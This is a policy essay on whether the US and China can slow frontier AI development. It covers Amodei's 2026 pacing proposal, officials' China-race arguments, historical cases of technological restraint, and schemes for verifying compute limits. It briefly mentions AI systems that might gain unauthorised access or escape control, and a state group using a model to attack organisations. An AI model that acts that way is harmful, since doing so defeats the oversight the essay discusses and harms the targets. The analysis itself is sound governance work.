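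Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held this view before Amodei's essay appeared. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Days before the essay, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Afterwards he talked mostly about liability. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him as refusing to relieve AI companies of responsibility for their products and adding that they "can slow down any time they want to".

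| Official | Reason that concerns China | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Whoever wins AI wins | The danger is a hoax; the government already has enough power over AI companies |
| Johnson | Regulation or a moratorium would cost the US its edge | Companies can regulate themselves |
| Bessent | Nothing else matters if China pulls ahead | Companies want the government to take on their liability |

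Johnson and Bessent both said that companies were free to slow down. That is hard to reconcile with their warnings about China, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink the American lead as much as a compulsory one. If they expected a slowdown to give China the lead, they should have urged companies against it. Perhaps they assumed that no company would really slow down, or perhaps they objected mainly to regulation and cited China because it was the most persuasive argument available.

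Johnson's argument is also stronger against a moratorium than against what Amodei proposed. In the earlier model, a full stop uses up an eight-month lead in eight months, while a 20% slowdown takes 40 months.

Other critics doubted Amodei's motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused him of seeking rules that would lock in Anthropic's advantage over newer companies. Some supporters of regulation were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes Trump's side.

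### The reaction in Beijing

China's commerce ministry responded that the essay confirmed an American drive to dominate AI. Stan notes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post like a statement of US government policy. The state newspaper Global Times interviewed Chinese researchers who argued that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead.

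Amodei wants the restrictions so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to keep China behind. The restrictions make the proposal safer for the United States but less attractive to China, whose cooperation it eventually needs.

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a second Global Times article, claims that both American camps aim to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in the article, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. A foreign ministry spokesperson was milder, saying that fear-mongering and vicious competition would hamper AI governance and calling for open and inclusive development.

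State media are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think, but they show that an American company's safety warning can reach the Chinese public as a story about American hostility.

### The White House accord

Trump summoned the heads of the largest AI companies to Washington, and on 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies also agreed to guard against AI systems gaining unauthorised access, and Trump planned a ten-person board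 to oversee AI safety. He used the occasion to support rapid data centre construction despite local concerns.

The accord had no dates for its main commitments until 3 December, when the White House said the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies promised to control their systems better but did not promise to slow their development. The accord may still slow some models a little, because an auditor who finds a serious fault could delay a release. But the auditor's findings are not legally binding, so a company that ignores them would only be breaking its promise.

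In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* because it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, who had begun work at Anthropic. He also asked for legislation that goes much further. One of his five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Anthropic released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 in November too. Developers had probably begun work on that model long before Amodei's essay, but Ma's prediction has so far held up.

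### What the episode can show

In September 2026 the president and the Speaker both cited China when rejecting limits on American companies. No Chinese model led the world at the time, and neither of them claimed that one did. This supports the second half of premise 5, that politicians can use a rival as a reason to reject restraint while the rival is still behind.

It does not show that fear of China caused the refusal. Trump also said the danger was a hoax, and someone who believes that has no reason to slow down even if China disappears. His administration had opposed AI regulation since January 2025. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued three months before the essay, gives the refusal to burden companies with regulation as one reason for the American lead. To isolate the effect of China, we would need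 to know what the same officials would have done without a rival, which nobody can observe.

The outcome also kept some restraint. Johnson wanted independent auditors and transparency from developers, and the accord provides some of both. Bessent was open to discussing shared risks with China, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). In June the same administration's use of export law had led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for everyone. Fear of foreign adversaries led to that restriction, so such fear doesn't always push governments towards fewer limits.

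Amodei provides better evidence that fear of a rival has some effect. He wants to slow down, and he runs one of the few companies whose decision would matter. Yet he wrote in November that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He told CBS that the toughest dilemma was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. He still wants restraint, but the fear limits how much he asks for. He also has a commercial reason to reject a pause, which makes it harder to tell how much the fear affects his position.

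### The China argument against state laws

American companies and politicians had used the argument for years before Amodei's essay, mostly against state regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing in part that AI's importance for competitiveness and national security called for federal rules instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them.

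In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that the American lead was narrow. Two months later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model would be disastrous for the country's lead. In 2023 he had suggested to the Senate that the government license such models. When Vice President JD Vance was asked in May 2025 about a pause in AI development, he wondered whether China would pause as well.

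The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race. This argument did not persuade the Senate, which removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Many senators worried that the ban would block laws protecting children and artists. California later passed SB 53, an AI law whose costs Scott Alexander has estimated.

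The executive branch was more receptive. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the July 2025 plan treats winning the AI race as a national security imperative. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026, the White House proposed a legislative framework that would override such laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, but Congress has not enacted it. These efforts fit the premise better than the September 2026 refusal does, because they aim to remove existing limits.

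Warnings about China have had the least influence in local politics. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Trump warned people who want to restrict data centres about China, while state lawmakers introduced such restrictions at a record pace. Pennsylvania's governor now requires developers to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment before they get state permits. New York paused permits for large data centres, and in November voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. People worried about their own electricity bills and water apparently give little weight to competition with China.

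The national public has not adopted the government's view either. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow. The poll does not measure how much the China argument changes people's minds. A survey experiment could, by showing the argument to a random half of respondents and comparing the two halves' support for regulation. Even a large effect might not matter much, since opponents of the state laws made the argument mainly to legislators and officials.

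### The case against the race narrative

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that countries give up safety rules in exchange for an expected lead over their rivals, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In his view, this exchange rests on three false promises: that the lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that it makes a country more secure. Each country drops its safeguards because it expects the other to do so, and both end up more exposed to misuse and accidents.

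Abiri argues that leads don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Such percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, and even a short lead could be valuable if AI soon automates AI research. Rapid catching up also supports the claim that Abiri opposes, because a follower that closes gaps quickly is better able to replace progress that the leader gives up. His argument works best if followers catch up mainly by copying, because a leader that slows down then gives its rival less to copy.

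His claim about innovation is the weakest of the three when applied to frontier AI. Clear rules can attract customers and investors by reducing uncertainty, but a rule meant to slow training would fail if it sped training up. His claim about security is stronger, because a model that helps people make biological weapons endangers both countries, whichever one built it.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an earlier version of this case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of running one, and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm because it discourages careful discussion of how to govern AI and may start a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that there is little evidence that China's government is racing towards superintelligence. His view fits Beijing's targets for adopting AI throughout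 the economy.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that the industry was using competition with China to resist privacy and antitrust rules that had little to do with frontier research. Altman's change of position between 2023 and 2025 is consistent with that argument, although DeepSeek's rise during those years gave him a real reason to worry more about China.

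Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but denies that Amodei has shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He notes that a country may lead in only some capabilities, by a little and for a short time, and asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it.

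### Why the fear can still be reasonable

The companies benefit from the argument, but it can still be right. China has several developers within months of the frontier, and its armed forces have planned for years to use AI throughout their operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Models have become much better at hacking since then, and a government would be negligent to ignore a rival's access to such tools.

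Bauschard's question about domination also weakens the defence less than it first appears to, because a Chinese lead could harm the United States without letting China dominate it. A lead of a few months in finding software flaws could let China break into important networks before their owners fixed the flaws. Officials also have to act before they know how large the advantage would be, and they can reasonably worry more about being behind than about having been too cautious.

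This fear justifies some policies better than others. By the earlier estimates, safety rules like those proposed so far would reduce the American lead only slightly, while unrestricted chip sales would let China undo much of the effect of a long American pause.

A government whose main concern was China would therefore restrict chip exports before it worried about audits. The Trump administration has not consistently done so. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. That could be right in the long run, but over the next few years the sales would narrow the American lead in AI more than would most of the safety rules that officials reject by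 citing competition with China.

### Predictions that come true because people believe them

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, using the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. The prediction that rivals will never slow down can work the same way. If Washington expects Beijing to keep advancing AI, it does so too, which gives Beijing good reason to continue as Washington expected.

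In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", saying the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States built a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up was only one cause of the Soviet build-up. Others included the Soviet leaders' humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

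A simple game shows when a prediction of this kind is self-fulfilling. Two countries each decide whether to hold back. The illustrative numbers give the value of each outcome to one country, with higher numbers better.

| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

If this country thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Holding back is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. If both countries are that confident, both hold back and neither has a reason to change course. If both are less confident, they both continue, although each would have preferred both to hold back.

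If continuing while the rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, continuing is better whatever the rival does, even for a country confident that its rival will hold back. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, which amounts to claiming that this value is very high. Amodei's warning implies that it is lower, because a country that wins with systems it can't control may not gain much. Their disagreement about whether AI is dangerous therefore extends to whether the race is avoidable.

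A self-fulfilling prediction can be true and still avoidable. An outside forecaster who expects American and Chinese leaders to keep distrusting each other can correctly predict that neither will slow down. But that forecast is a poor reason for a leader on either side to refuse restraint, because refusing helps make it come true. Johnson's claim that a moratorium would lose the edge to China is a prediction about China's behavior, made by someone who helps decide what the United States will do.

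One government can't solve the problem just by becoming more trusting. If it held back and its rival continued, it would get the worst outcome in the table, so it needs some evidence about the rival's intentions. Even if nobody believed the prediction, some Chinese development would continue whatever Washington did, because Chinese companies want customers and the Chinese government wants more productive factories.

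## Restraint by one country and by several

Premise 6 is that rivals will not agree to slow down together. Governments have held back from other technologies, sometimes alone and sometimes by agreement, and these cases are evidence about both this premise and the rest of the argument. When one country stopped, others were usually free to continue. Some did, but in several cases the technology still slowed down.

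### When one country stopped

In June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am announced options on the Anglo-French Concorde, President John F. Kennedy said the US government would help develop an American supersonic airliner. Fear of a rival helped start the programme, but in March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding it, despite supporters' warnings that foreign manufacturers would take the market. The vote followed years of objections to the programme's cost, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere.

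Britain, France and the Soviet Union did carry on with supersonic airliners. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered service, all with the British and French national airlines. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003, so the top speed of passenger flight fell despite three governments' support.

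High fuel costs were one reason. Another was the US government's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which closed many routes that might have made the aircraft profitable. State backing kept Concorde flying for 27 years but did not produce a successor. The case is a weak guide to AI, though, because customers already pay large sums for AI, while few airlines ever wanted Concorde.

Stem-cell research recovered much faster. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. Private donors and state governments could still fund work on new lines. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to track how much scientists in each country built on the field's founding papers. American output fell 35–40% below what they would have expected without the policy, with most of the shortfall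 between 2001 and 2003. Output then rebounded, mainly because of researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners.

Money from elsewhere helped, including $3 billion for stem-cell research that California's voters approved in 2004. President Obama lifted the federal restriction in 2009. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka had already reported a way around the dispute in 2006, when he turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones without using an embryo. This fits Bostrom's conjecture about indirect routes. The study measured American research, not the world's rate of progress, so it can't show whether the frontier slowed. It does suggest that a limit on one source of money has its largest effect in the first few years and hurts the best-connected researchers least.

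Nuclear power only partly fits the argument from rival governments, because some countries have held back from it at a large estimated cost. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) says that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Germany shut down all 17 of its reactors, and the think tank CNAS (2025) says this made the country more dependent on Russian fuel. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars a year by resisting nuclear power. China, however, kept building and now has more reactors under construction than any other country.

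But nuclear technology advanced more slowly. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. Then costs began to rise, and Korzekwa argues that because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply and safely. Germany developed a reactor fueled by ceramic-coated pebbles but closed its prototype in 1989. China eventually revived the abandoned design and began commercial operation of such a reactor in December 2023, 34 years later. This was a very long delay, although a determinist could point out that someone did build the reactor in the end.

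### When several countries held back

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Scientists in many countries condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. No other country took over his work. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive, and that they never explicitly agreed to refrain.

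Restraint on embryo editing is probably the best counterexample to the idea that someone will always continue. However, a country would wait decades for the benefits, and the restraint may not last. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up working on embryo editing, had considered operating in the United Arab Emirates.

Biological weapons are the best example on the other side. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention that banned such weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials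 blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its laboratory directors defected in 1989.

Soviet scientists went well beyond where the Americans had stopped. In this field, one state's secret programme advanced the frontier while its main rival held back and most of the world had agreed to a ban. The weapons gave the Soviet Union no obvious military advantage, and the United States did not restart its own programme.

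In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The United States stationed inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside one at Magna in Utah. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, cites these inspections as evidence that rivals can check each other.

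The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. China had never joined and by then had built a large force of such missiles. The agreement between the two leading powers worked for decades, but it became less attractive to them as a third country caught up.

### The trouble with lists of restraint

Many more cases support the argument that restraint is possible. Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, lists technologies that she thinks people slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort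 to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) covers a longer period and a wider range of motives. Maas, a legal scholar, reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, and that Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. In a comment on the survey, he put the total at about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more analysis.

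One objection is that people who look for examples of restraint will find them. Neither list counts the attempts at restraint that failed, and some entries have other explanations. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but electric cars also had a short range. Grace's list includes fracking, but that example supports her opponents. Although France banned fracking in 2011 and New York announced a ban in 2014, drillers in other states made the United States the world's largest producer of oil and gas.

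Maas replies that memory is biased in the opposite direction, because the weapons that states built are well known and the ones they abandoned are mostly forgotten. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, since states would otherwise have raced to build it. He is probably right that this happens. The lists show that restraint sometimes succeeds, which refutes a claim that it never can, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds, because nobody knows which bias is larger.

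The historical record is closest to complete for nuclear weapons, because there were few programmes and historians have looked hard for them. The two leading countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, never gave up their programmes. Many of the countries that did were under an ally's protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop. This record is better evidence that leading countries can restrain those behind them than that they will restrain themselves.

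Grace also describes a mistake that helps explain why people find the strong claim that a slowdown will not happen appealing. They treat any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited, so a delay that can't last forever seems to them like no delay at all.

### Where AI fits

Four features help explain why some restraint lasted: how profitable it was to continue, how useful the technology was to armed forces, how easily others could detect a breach, and how many suppliers or states could continue.

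| Technology | Profit from continuing | Military value | Can others see a breach? | Who could continue | What happened to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | None without subsidy | Low | Yes | A few states | Went backwards |
| Embryonic stem cells | Distant | Very low | Partly | Many laboratories | Unclear |
| Nuclear power | Depends on state support | Low for power plants | Yes | A few suppliers | Slowed |
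| Germline editing | Small so far | Very low | Often not | Many laboratories | Nearly stopped |
| Biological weapons | None | Uncertain | No | Many states | Advanced in secret |
| Medium-range missiles | None | High | Yes, with inspectors | A few states | Two countries gave them up |
| Frontier AI | High | High | Data centres yes, their work no | Very few | Still advancing |

Profit makes restraint harder for AI than for anything else in the table. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt the lessons of his own cases. Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but no company could collect most of that value, whereas AI developers can charge for their products. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long, uncertain path to completion and no profitable uses along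 the way. Each new AI model, by contrast, has immediate uses.

High military value does not necessarily prevent countries from agreeing to limit a technology. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up missiles that mattered to them because each received concessions in return and could verify them. Those missiles had no civilian use, however, while a government that limits AI for military reasons also gives up better software and perhaps new medicines.

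AI's most favourable feature for restraint is its small number of suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while the goods under nuclear export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Satellite images can reveal a gigawatt data centre, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. Korzekwa makes a similar comparison with nuclear plants, which are obvious early in construction. He also points out that most past risks grew with the amount of a technology in use, whereas one sufficiently dangerous AI system might threaten everyone. Restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would therefore slow frontier AI progress but might still not prevent a disaster.

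### When rivals have a reason to agree

Grace uses a simple game to argue that AI need not be an arms race. Two countries each decide whether to build powerful AI, and a country that builds loses one unit. If either country builds, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and both countries lose ten units. If there is no catastrophe, a country that built alone takes ten units from the other. The table shows the average result for one country.

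| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Whatever the rival does, a country does better by building if p is below 0.45 and by holding back if p is above 0.9. Between those values, each country does best by copying the other, so both would keep an agreement they trusted, even without penalties for breaking it.

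Grace acknowledges that the numbers are made up, and human extinction would clearly be a loss more than ten times the cost of building AI. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, building against a restrained rival is worthwhile only when p is below 9/110, or about 8%. The upper limit stays at 90%, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which a country wants to do what its rival does. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Leaders who shared his estimate would have a reason to agree in this version of the game.

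President Trump has called the danger a hoax, which puts p near zero. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, identifies this as a serious problem for agreements. He notes that a leader who doesn't believe in the risk may race regardless and may not even want everyone else to slow down. A better inspection system wouldn't change that leader's mind. Carlsmith also worries that joint restraint could concentrate power over AI or give ground to authoritarian states, so even someone who accepts the danger might reject a particular agreement.

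### What a joint limit would need

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a limit could work. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under his plan, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, install monitoring that can detect forbidden training, and restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute. Each country would apply these rules at home and let other countries verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models that weren't dangerous.

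The plan concentrates on training because training is easier to find than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove to another country that every copy is gone, since the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a more dangerous one. Amodei has said that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already have much stronger models than those they have released. If any of these models meets Barnett's definition, it is too late for a limit on training to prevent that model, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people run it.

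Better algorithms could also defeat the limit. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors ignore clusters of fewer than 100. A cluster small enough to be ignored could train the same model after about 6.3 years if the requirement falls threefold each year, or after about 20 months if it falls sixtyfold. Restricting research would extend those times, but governments would have to check what researchers are thinking about, which is much harder than counting chips.

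Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible. He classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including further algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models. He classes four as reversible, including states' refusal to accept international inspection. The refusal that premise 6 predicts could therefore end while the technical obstacles remained. If governments change their minds in 2032, they may no longer be able to agree on an enforceable limit.

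Belfield proposes institutions modelled on nuclear controls. An international agency would check how countries regulate frontier training, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites. Countries without certified rules could not import the best chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would fail to respond in time if they were running an undeclared training run.

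Access to chips would be a strong incentive for the Gulf states, which have no comparable supply of their own. But a limit on frontier development has to bind the leading countries, and access to chips would be a weaker incentive for China, which already faces export controls and is building its own chip industry, and would not restrain the United States. The nuclear treaty on which Belfield bases the idea has the same imbalance, since it allowed five countries to keep their weapons.

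So only a few countries would need to take part. Barnett thinks the United States and China could agree on a limit and bring in their allies, although this would become harder if more countries developed frontier AI or the two went to war. He cites American and Soviet inspections under the START nuclear treaties as a precedent, but doubts that leaders would accept anything similar for AI today.

Early arms control covered only what each side could see. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first AI agreement might similarly cover the number and location of large data centres, which satellites can check, and leave the work inside them for later. This would give each country better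 evidence about the other, though it would not directly slow frontier progress.

### What one actor can do alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an AI company can slow its own work but not its competitors', and that the same is true of countries. In their view, a company that pauses alone may fall years behind without making anyone safer. They add that investors make slowing down even harder. Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and much of that spending depends on continued progress.

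Their argument is convincing for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that if either stopped, the other would keep the frontier moving with little delay. The argument is much weaker for countries. If every American developer stopped, China would first have to close a gap of several months, and by the earlier estimates it would then move more slowly. The United States can also slow other countries by withholding chips, a power that no AI company has over its competitors.

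Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" for one kind of unilateral restraint, in which a developer that is ahead uses some of its lead for safety work. An American company might have a few weeks to use this way, and the United States as a whole might have several months, or more if the government enforced its chip controls. Neither requires China's agreement, but using the national lead would require the US government to restrain all American developers at once.

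*Who Can Say No?* asks each company to publish who can stop a model's training or release, who outside the company checks the decision, and how long checking takes compared with building. It does not ask anyone to slow down. The paper examines 50 older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and finds that almost all began when one party adopted a single rule on its own. Like lists of restraint, this sample is open to the objection that it includes only cases that survived, and many single rules presumably led nowhere. Still, published records would help outsiders check any later agreement, and a company can start keeping them without waiting for its rivals.

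### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

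These commitments to a dialogue and an incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't limit training or let inspectors into data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to station inspectors at each other's missile factories until 1987.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

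Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a narrower understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even if the agreement Bessent described were put in writing, it would restrict how armed forces use AI, not how capable the models become.

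*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of AI's dangers with Xi's insistence on human control, so the September visit also complicates the usual picture of a cautious democracy and a reckless rival. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if the United States wanted to slow down and only feared that China would race ahead, China could propose that both slow down. Xi called for safeguards in autumn 2026, but he has not publicly offered a limit on Chinese training, and the United States doesn't currently want one. Premise 6 is therefore true for now, in large part because of American reluctance.

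### Fewer decision-makers and more places to hide

State control can make an agreement easier to reach. Soviet leaders had long treated on-site inspection as spying, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections within three years of taking power. An American president, by contrast, usually needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty by 93 votes to 5, but it never voted on SALT II, an arms agreement President Carter signed in 1979. The Chinese government could stop the country's AI companies as abruptly as it stopped the tutoring industry.

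The same control makes promises harder to trust. The Soviet government could sign the Biological Weapons Convention and hide thousands of scientists' work from the public, and no independent press or court could expose it. Barnett warns that states may refuse to open military data centres and classified research programmes to inspectors. Refusal would be a problem even if they had no secret AI programme, because their rivals would need proof of that.

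A frontier programme would also be difficult to hide because it would need a great deal of power, many advanced chips, and skilled people whose disappearance others might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Barnett likewise expects that outsiders would notice if a government recruited many of the relatively few researchers who can advance the frontier.

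AI development in China is easier to check now than it would be in state laboratories. The leading Chinese developers are companies that sell their models abroad and often publish the weights, so foreigners can test what they have built. Moving this work into military facilities to protect it would make it easier for Beijing to order a halt, but much harder to convince Washington that the work had stopped. Beijing would have the same doubts if the US government took over American laboratories.
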